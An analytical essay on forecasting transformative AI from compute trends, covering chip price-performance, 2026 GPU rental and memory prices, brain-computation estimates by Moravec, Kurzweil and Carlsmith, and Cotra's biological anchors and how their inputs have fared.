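The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, with spending in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted line rises by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI also refitted the line to random samples of the data, drawn with replacement, which gave a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, still gives this rate.

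Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, which are peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 16,000 trillion either way. The measure therefore excludes most of the one-time gain from switching to shorter numbers. A developer who makes that switch gets more operations per dollar than the 49% implies.

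Hardly any quarters followed the fitted line. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023, gave only about a quarter more performance per dollar by the end of 2025, because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation lowered its real price further. But the GB300, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at $26,000. Blackwell's share of spending rose from about a fifth at the end of 2024 to nearly four fifths a year later, which raised average price-performance.

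The series thus contains one big step, and the slope of a line fitted to it depends heavily on where the series begins and ends. A dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025, which is growth of only about 40% a year. Epoch AI's interval includes that rate, but no one can predict the size of the next step by resampling the same three years.

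A longer comparison suggests that Blackwell was part of a steadier trend. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI puts the gain in performance per dollar at 37-fold, which is consistent with these rounded figures. Over nine years, that is a doubling every 1.7 years, or growth of 49% a year, the same rate as in the short series.

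The exact match is partly luck, since counting nine and a half years instead of nine would give 46%. But ending with the H100 instead of Blackwell gives a similar result. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 bought in early 2023 was about 13 times as cost-effective as the P100, or 44% a year over seven years. These figures use the peak speeds of a few chips from one company, so they are only a check on the estimate.

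### Sellers' margins

Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centres and did not sell them, so Epoch AI used what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. Partly because of this difference, Google's and Amazon's chips look like much better value in these data. Compared with an H100 at its 2025 price, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times the performance per dollar and Amazon's Trainium2 gives 4.4 times, while Nvidia's GB300 gives only 2.3 times.

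That profit is large. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia's direct costs are therefore about $25 for every $100 of sales. If Epoch AI priced the GB300 at that cost, the chip would score about 9 on the same scale, well ahead of the TPU. The calculation is rough because the margin covers the whole company, but it suggests that Google's apparent lead comes from accounting.

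A change in margins can also look like a change in technology. A chip's price equals its cost divided by one minus the margin, so at a 75% margin it sells for four times its cost. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price of the same chip would halve, and a fitted trend would show an extra doubling in computation per dollar. Selling at cost would add only two doublings in total. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71 or 72% next quarter as shipments of its new Rubin chips grow, but that could reflect higher costs as easily as lower prices.

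### Rents and memory prices in 2026

A developer who rents chips pays for power and buildings too, so rent is a better guide to the price of computation:

**price per operation = hourly rent ÷ operations performed in an hour**

An existing chip does about the same work every hour, so any rise in its rent raises the price of computation on it by the same percentage. With plenty of supply, old chips should get cheaper to rent as better ones appear. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, an old chip's rent has to fall by about a third each year to stay competitive.

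GPU rental prices mostly rose in 2026. In April, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported that the price of Nvidia computing time had risen about 48% in recent months even though supply was growing. By August, renting an H100 cost nearly $3 an hour, up from just under $2 at the start of the year, according to data from the price tracker Silicon Data cited in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from another tracker, Ornn, found that by October the H200's rental price had risen 160% and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original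 rate.

The rise was uneven. In May, the price of renting an H200 fell from about $7 to $4 an hour in three weeks, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*.

Buying the hardware also became more expensive. AI servers need a lot of memory, and Liu's *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* reported that heavy demand for scarce memory chips and other components had quickly pushed up the prices of Nvidia's servers. In August Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's biggest customers could expect to pay over 15% more in many cases, according to AInauten's *Nvidia Notifies Customers About AI-Related Price Hikes*. Barchart's *Memory Prices Heat Finally Reaches Nvidia* reports that an analyst at GF Securities expects memory to make up 20% of the materials cost of AI racks in 2027 and thinks Nvidia will halve the memory it attaches to each central processor in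 one of its racks. A 15% price increase cancels about four months of progress at 49% a year. Epoch AI's series does not include this increase because it stops at the end of 2025 and covers only the price of the chip module, not the server around it.

By late November the market seemed to be weakening. The Information reported in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* that suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stock. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises that report, an executive at one AI service provider said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40% within weeks. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

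Part of the surplus came from a US rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires certain overseas data centres with Chinese customers to obtain a licence before they buy advanced American chips. According to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*, owners who had meant to serve those customers put thousands of B300s, from the Blackwell generation, up for sale. Yet eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* reports that anyone who ordered new B300s from Nvidia's partners that month faced a wait of 26 to 40 weeks. It is too early to tell whether the shortage is ending or the rule has only moved some chips to different customers.

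The rental indices disagree about both the level and the direction of rents, so they do not settle the matter. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest figures, which are far above those of other trackers.

| Chip | Index | Reported by | Period in 2026 | Hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Silicon Data | 聯合新聞網 | January to August | From just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 |
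| B200 | Ornn | Asianet Newsable | January to October | Up 120% |
| B200 | Ornn | NOWnews | 8 to 24 November | Down 8.8% |
| B200 | Implied price | EconoTimes | Week to 28 November | Up 4.7% to $9.52 |
| B300 | Implied price | EconoTimes | Week to 28 November | Down 5.7% to $10.85 |
| B300 | Liquid Compute | Mint | Late October until after 19 November | From $7.72 to $7.19 |

Renting a B300 costs about 50% more on one index than on another at roughly the same time, partly because the indices count different things. S&P Global Energy, which launched its own daily price assessments on 1 December, says that rents differ by provider, type of service and contract. It prices on-demand chips separately from interruptible ones, which the provider can take back. Most computing is also sold under private long-term contracts that no public index covers. Purchase prices, at least, also vary by location.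 A rack of B300s costs about $600,000 on the international market, but a buyer in China reportedly paid $2.8 million for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A forecaster tracking rents should follow one index and one type of contract, because joining two indices could create a jump larger than a year of real change.

When chips are scarce, computation can become more expensive to rent even as the price-performance of hardware improves, because rents depend on current demand. Suppose a B200 does 2.5 times the work of an H100. On Silicon Data's figures, the work an H100 does in an hour cost about $2 on either chip at the start of 2026 (for the B200, $5 ÷ 2.5). By August it cost about $3 on an H100 and $2.26 on a B200. A customer who stayed with the H100 paid 50% more for the same work, and one who switched to the B200 still paid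 13% more. The higher rents went to those who already owned the chips. Meanwhile, a company buying chips outright could get more performance per dollar by choosing the B200.

If supply catches up, competition should push rents back towards the cost of owning and running a chip, and rents would then follow the hardware trend again. It is therefore better to treat scarcity on this scale as a higher starting price than as a new rate of change. A 50% rise in rent causes a one-time setback to a forecast of about 0.6 of a doubling in computation per dollar.

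### Choices that change the answer

The measured rate of decline depends on the time window, most of all for rental prices. Cast AI, a cloud-software company, found that an H100 was 88% cheaper to rent in September 2025 than in January 2024, a fall of about 72% a year, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. Cast AI expected prices to drop sharply again in the coming quarters, but they rose over the following year. Hardware prices are steadier but still move in steps, so a window should span several generations of chips.

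List prices for chips suit a laboratory that buys hardware and keeps it busy for years, as long as the costs of power and buildings are added, but they could be badly wrong for one that plans to rent next year. AI Impacts left rents out of its 2017 trend because cloud computing had appeared to cost around a hundred times as much as other forms of computing in 2015, so hardware prices might have had little influence on rents.

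Analysts mostly use peak speed because chip makers publish it. AI Impacts assumed that actual speed is lower by a roughly constant factor, which would leave the trend unchanged. That assumption now looks doubtful for inference, the work of running a trained model. Epoch AI estimated how many requests the world's AI chips could handle at once in long tasks where a model acts as an agent, accounting for memory and the links between chips. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the capacity of all the chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.6-fold by peak 8-bit speed. The larger figure is a modelled estimate, and when Epoch AI checked its model against a real AI system, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

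The measured rate can depend as much on the number format as on the choice of chips. In a 2019 study by Asya Bergal, which Epoch AI summarises, the price-performance of GPUs doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic and every 3.0 years in 16-bit. It doubled every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch AI distrusts this last figure, which it thinks rests on nine data points. Forecasters should still use the format in which developers will run the predicted system.

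Adjusting for inflation matters least over short periods, because the difference compounds. Epoch AI's rate of improvement drops from 49% a year to 45% without the adjustment, since general inflation offsets part of the fall in real prices. Over ten years, 49% a year is a 54-fold improvement and 45% is 41-fold, so a forecaster who sets the budget in today's dollars should use the inflation-adjusted rate.

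## Deciding how much computation is required

To get a date from a price trend, a forecaster has to decide how much computation the AI will require. Most forecasters have used the human brain as a guide because it already does what they want a machine to do. Early forecasters asked when a computer would work as fast as a brain. Later ones estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized AI model, which is a far larger amount.

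### Estimates of the brain's speed

Moravec, the roboticist whose price data Nordhaus drew on, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It was one of the few parts of the nervous system whose job computers could already do. His argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) goes like this:

- The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
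- A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions per second. Engineers write this as 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

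The last step is the least reliable, because it assumes that every cubic centimetre of brain does as much computation as the same volume of retina. Moravec checked the result against chess. He estimated that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no measurement of that efficiency, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

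In 2001 Kurzweil instead counted connections, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection. This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

The most careful estimate is probably Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy after he consulted more than 30 experts. He compared four methods. The first estimates how many operations are needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its functions. The second takes the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole, as Moravec did. The third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics allows for computing. The fourth, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, uses the brain's internal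 communication as evidence of its capacity.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanisms, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which builds on his work, quotes the figures behind such estimates. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries between one signal every ten seconds and two signals a second. That makes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second, so Carlsmith's range allows for something like 1 to 100 operations per signal. Kurzweil's figure is near the top of the range because he assumed 200 calculations a second at every connection, at least a hundred times the signal rate.

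Carlsmith put less weight than Moravec did on the retina as a guide to the whole brain, partly because it differs from the rest of the brain. Some recent models of retinal neurons also imply higher estimates. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

These figures estimate how much computation would be enough, but the minimum could be lower because a machine might do the same tasks with less computation than the brain uses. Carlsmith also made the large assumption that the machine has all the memory and internal communication it needs. One researcher who simulated a brain lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

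Copying the brain's biology takes much more computation than matching its performance. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for emulating a brain at three levels of detail.

Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 can be used to convert each estimate into a price. At that time, a dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

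| Estimate | Operations per second | Cost of the chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | $110 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $1,100 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | $11,000 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $230,000 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | $1.1 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, least detailed level | 10¹⁸ | $11 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, most detailed level | 10²⁵ | $110 trillion |

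These costs are based on peak speed, exclude servers and power, and count an instruction, a calculation and a 16-bit operation as equivalent. Even so, on all but the emulation estimates, a small company could afford the chips to match a brain's speed.

### How the early dates turned out

In 1998, Moravec predicted that $1,000 would buy the speed of a brain in the 2020s. He put that speed at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second, just short of his estimate. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so that sum in 1998 dollars already bought more than 10¹⁴.

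Instructions and FLOP are different units, though. Many of a program's instructions fetch, compare and move data, so a billion instructions usually contain fewer than a billion FLOP. Grace used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers, which converts Moravec's figure to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. By Epoch AI's averages, $1,000 already bought that much in early 2023. Allowing for chips that run below their peak speed moves the date later instead. If they reach only a third of their peak, as Cotra assumed, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁴ operations per second in about 2029 at the recent rate of improvement. With either adjustment, the date still falls within the decade Moravec predicted.

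Moravec was less accurate about the form this computing power would take. He expected it in home computers before 2030, but $1,000 today buys only a small fraction of a data-centre chip. He also lost confidence in his date and, according to Grace, wrote in 2009 that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. So far, his original forecast has been more accurate than the revised one.

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy his larger figure around 2023. In early 2023 it bought about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, and his figure was nearly 600 times higher. By the end of 2025 the gap had narrowed to a factor of about 230. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, the gap will close around 2039. His brain estimate was 200 times Moravec's, but he predicted the same decade as Moravec did because he expected price-performance to double every year or faster. He also assumed that the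 calculations in a neural network would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Shorter number formats have provided some of that saving, but even with 4-bit numbers, $1,000 would have bought less than a fiftieth of his target at the end of 2025.

Moravec predicted the price of computing well but underestimated how much people would spend on AI. In 1998 the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the human brain's computing power, yet he thought nobody would use one for AI. He saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. He thought AI had to wait until a machine's "brain" cost about $1,000. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to Epoch AI.

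His own paper contains the reason. He expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computers inside the robots, then copy the result into all of them. Because they could copy the trained mind, manufacturers would have good reason to spend millions on the first one.

Grace thought $1,000 was too low even for a machine that nobody copies. A machine that lasted three years and replaced a worker earning around $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million. She calculated that the amount of computation Moravec thought necessary cost only about $3 an hour in 2015. If his estimate was correct and hardware mattered much more than software, machines should already have been replacing people on a huge scale. They were not, so either the estimate was too low or the software was missing.

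### Running a mind and training one

All of these figures are speeds for running a mind that already works. Training it first takes far more computation than a single use, because training runs the model over and over. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that recognises images. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played nearly five million games against itself during training.

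The difference between the computation needed to train a model and to run it is even larger for a model the size of a brain. Cotra assumed that such a model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and her estimates of its training compute start at about 10³¹ FLOP. A machine just fast enough to run the model would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 30 million years, to train it. The date when someone can buy enough hardware to run such a model is therefore a poor guide to when anyone can train one.

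Counting training compute also partly addresses the objection that hardware is useless without software. Carlsmith notes that training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write. A forecast based on training compute therefore accounts for some of the difficulty of creating the software, as long as a known training method would work at that scale.

### The biological anchors

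Cotra's report estimates how much compute it would have taken to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She could not calculate this directly, so she considered six quantities from biology, which she called anchors, that might be reasonable guides.

Three of the anchors share a formula:

**training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points**

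For the first factor, she used 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human designs might be less efficient than evolved ones. The number of data points depends on the model's number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. She assumed about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She estimated from experiments on existing models that the data needed grows with the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8.

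The remaining factor, which she called the effective horizon length, was her biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A second or so may be enough when the task is predicting the next word of a text, but the result of planning a research project might not be clear for months.

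The estimate depends heavily on the horizon length. A simplified calculation with one data point per parameter gives 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon. A three-second horizon then requires about 10³¹ FLOP and a one-year horizon about 10³⁸, which are also the two ends of Cotra's range of medians for these anchors. The table uses the same shortcut for the medium-horizon and genome anchors.

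| Anchor | Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a person growing up | 10²⁴, raised to 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, seconds or minutes per data point | About 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per data point | About 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, hours or days per data point | About 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 30% |
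| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, months or years per data point | About 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training must repeat the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, the time from birth to about age 32. Cotra multiplied the result by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, because AI models learn much less efficiently than people. She calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

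For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might do 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought engineers could do better than natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations and clearer tests of success, but she didn't lower the figure, to allow for things she might have missed.

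The genome anchor is used because evolution searched through compact genomes rather than every possible arrangement of synapses. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so a model with that many parameters would need far less data. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, arguing that if it were easy, they would already have done it to save money.

She used similar reasoning to rule out the smallest amounts of computation. AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. If so little computation could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have built one. She therefore assigned roughly zero probability to amounts below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

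The weights are personal judgements. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less computation would work, but could see how someone else might say one third. Her estimates are useful mainly because she wrote down each assumption separately, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes.

### From an amount to a date

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the price stops falling after about 50 years, by which time 20 halvings have reduced it by a factor of about a million.

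She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* reports that this sum doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest national economy, then grows with that economy at about 3% a year. In the model, software progress cuts the required computation by a factor of about 1.3 each year for about 45 years, then stops.

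According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report, the probability that transformative AI has arrived reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and nearly 80% in 2100. Strictly speaking, these are the chances that somebody can afford the training run. The evolution anchor alone does not reach 50% until about 2090. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computation than even that anchor.

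The best-known forecast of this kind gets less than a third of its progress, measured in orders of magnitude, from falling hardware prices. A price that halves every 2.5 years falls about 7,000-fold between 2020 and 2052, or nearly four orders of magnitude. Software contributes about as much. Spending adds three orders of magnitude as it rises from AlphaStar's $1 million to $1 billion in 2025, and at least two more as it grows to 1% of a large economy.

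That third still matters. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model amounts to an assumption that Moore's Law continues. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls it too optimistic to expect the cost of computing to halve every 2.5 years for 50 years. It also argues that using single values for such inputs makes Cotra's final range of dates too narrow.

Superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) supplied their own inputs to Cotra's model during a tournament on existential risk. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their inputs gave different dates from hers mainly because they disagreed with her about how fast prices would fall and spending would grow. Their forecast of FLOP per dollar was less accurate than hers.

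### How the report's inputs fared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looked back at the report in 2026, relying on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared the inputs with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on price and spending. Her large error was in software, which improved about threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold she had assumed. Over ten years, that is the difference between a 14-fold gain and a 59,000-fold one.

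Cotra warned that software progress was the input she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not directly optimise a system that nobody had built. Later research found that the speed of software progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, and hard ones.

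Crox put the corrected inputs into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, which also allowed for AI speeding up its own development. This moved the forecast date of AGI to 2030, from 2043 with Davidson's own inputs. The threefold rate is an estimate from a few years of data, so the new date may not hold up any better than the old one.

Cotra had already moved her own median earlier, to about 2040, in her 2022 post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. One reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough, one that automated most AI research and could then help build systems that automate the rest of science. She had also come to think such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short-horizon training more plausible.

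In 2022, DeepMind's experiments with a model called Chinchilla suggested that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, not to its 0.8th power. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters would then need 1,000 times as much data, instead of about 250 times as much.

Commenters on Cotra's post disagreed about whether this meant later dates. It raises the required computation if a forecaster insists on a brain-sized model, but a forecaster who asks only for a certain level of performance should expect earlier dates, because a better balance of size and data achieves that performance with less computation. One commenter added that a brain cannot easily get more data, since that would take a longer life or faster neurons. Evolution may have made brains large to compensate, in which case a smaller model with more data could do as well. I think this is a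 serious problem for any forecast that fixes the model's size in advance.

### The lower anchors and the training runs since 2020

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. According to Astral Codex Ten, the computation used in the largest training runs has since grown 3.6-fold a year. If that rate held from 2020 to 2026, the largest runs now use between 6 × 10²⁶ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is an extrapolation, but it is good enough for comparisons across so many orders of magnitude.

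On this estimate, developers passed the unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2021 and are now close to the adjusted one of 10²⁷. They would need about 15,000 times as much computation to reach the short-horizon anchor. But the anchors assume 2020 software. If software has improved threefold a year since then, a 2026 run achieves what would have taken about 700 times as much computation in 2020, or roughly 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is well above the adjusted lifetime anchor and about a twentieth of the short-horizon one.

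Cotra's method requires moving probability from amounts of computation that developers have tried to amounts that they haven't. Anyone who thinks transformative AI has not arrived should therefore give the lifetime anchor even less than the 5% that she gave it.

Astral Codex Ten goes further and rules out the short-horizon anchor too. It cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Systems had long since mastered tasks of a few seconds and were approaching tasks of a full day, yet they were not transformative. This argument confuses METR's measure with Cotra's horizon, which is the length of experience needed to judge a change during training. If models trained largely on predicting the next word can now do work that takes people hours, short-horizon training looks more promising than it did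 in 2020.

### Do brains and machines use computation in comparable ways?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Astral Codex Ten responded to the essay at length.

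The comparison works well against Moravec and Kurzweil, who based their forecasts on a single figure for the brain. It is weaker against Carlsmith and Cotra. Carlsmith asked what computing budget would be large enough to match the brain's performance by any method, and did not claim that the brain performs anything like FLOPs. Cotra spread her estimate across 14 orders of magnitude, from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹, because she did not know which comparison was relevant.

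Karnofsky made a more modest case in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report on his blog, Cold Takes. He called hers the forecast he found most informative, with caveats, and also listed conclusions that need fewer of its assumptions. He wrote that AI models will probably become comparable in size to the brain within a decade or so, and that if the report's trends hold, even the largest amounts of computation it considers will probably become affordable this century. On this reading, forecasters can use the anchors to estimate roughly when a lack of computing power will no longer explain a failure to build transformative AI.

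But the upper bound is also incomplete, because the evolution anchor counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Repeating evolution would also require a simulated world for the animals to live in, which Cotra took as given, and that world might take more computation to simulate than the animals.

Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such change of method had happened by 2026 and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra expected. Her framework has so far done better than her forecast, which is roughly the opposite of what Yudkowsky predicted. Existing methods improved much faster than she assumed, so he may still be right about the date.

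### What an order of magnitude costs in years

Kurzweil wrote that even if his brain estimate were wrong by orders of magnitude, the date would move by "a relatively small number of years". At the yearly doubling he observed in the 1990s, one order of magnitude takes 3.3 years. Others have measured slower rates, which give longer delays. The next table shows the delays at these rates for one order of magnitude, for the four between the ends of Carlsmith's range, and for the seven between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

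| Measured rate | Doubling time (years) | One order | Four orders | Seven orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 25 years to 2015 | 1.2 | 4 years | 16 years | 28 years |
| Nordhaus, 1945 to 2006 | 1.5 | 5 years | 20 years | 36 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 | 6 years | 23 years | 40 years |
| Epoch AI, 2006 to 2021 | 2.5 | 8 years | 33 years | 57 years |
| AI Impacts, to 2017 | 3 to 4.8 | 10 to 16 years | 40 to 64 years | 70 to 112 years |

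Kurzweil's remark is fair when the error is small and computing gets cheaper quickly, but the actual uncertainty is too large for it to hold. If a forecaster relies on cheaper hardware alone and cannot choose between Cotra's short and long horizons, the forecast spans about 40 years, even at Epoch AI's latest rate.

Rising spending and more efficient software shorten these delays. Astral Codex Ten estimates that computation and software efficiency together grow 10.7-fold a year, so gaining an order of magnitude takes about a year. But much of that growth comes from larger budgets, and when budgets stop growing, each order of magnitude will take longer again.

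## Calculating a date and testing it against a slower price decline

The basic formula keeps the budget and the software fixed. A forecaster can let both of them improve by multiplying three yearly growth factors:

**growth per year = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × growth in software efficiency**

The wait is then:

**years = log(required computation ÷ computation used today) ÷ log(growth per year)**

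With these factors included, a complete halt in the price decline might delay the forecast date by little more than a year or postpone it forever, depending on how long spending keeps growing and software keeps improving.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced at any time) has grown 5× a year since 2020, and training costs are growing 3.5× a year. Chip price-performance has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in price-performance gives 5.2× a year, which is close to the 5× growth in compute even though the series cover different years.

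Because these factors multiply, their shares must be compared on a logarithmic scale. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth (log 1.49 ÷ log 5), and bigger budgets account for the rest. At the lower rate of 1.35× that Epoch AI used in an earlier analysis, hardware's share is under a fifth.

Epoch AI has also divided the growth in training compute since 2018 by physical cause. Each year, chips became 1.41× as fast, developers used 1.69× as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53× as long. These changes account for roughly 27%, 40% and 33% of the growth. The share from faster chips is close to the share from falling prices, but the two measure different things, since a chip that is twice as fast may also cost twice as much.

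Developers can't lengthen training runs indefinitely. If a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, starting earlier gives it more days of computing, but on older chips and with older methods. If hardware and software together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective computing in a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ g. With software improving 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years.

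That matches the 8.6-month limit in Epoch AI's analysis. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Run length has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. If it stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute drops from 5× a year to about 3.6×, though developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

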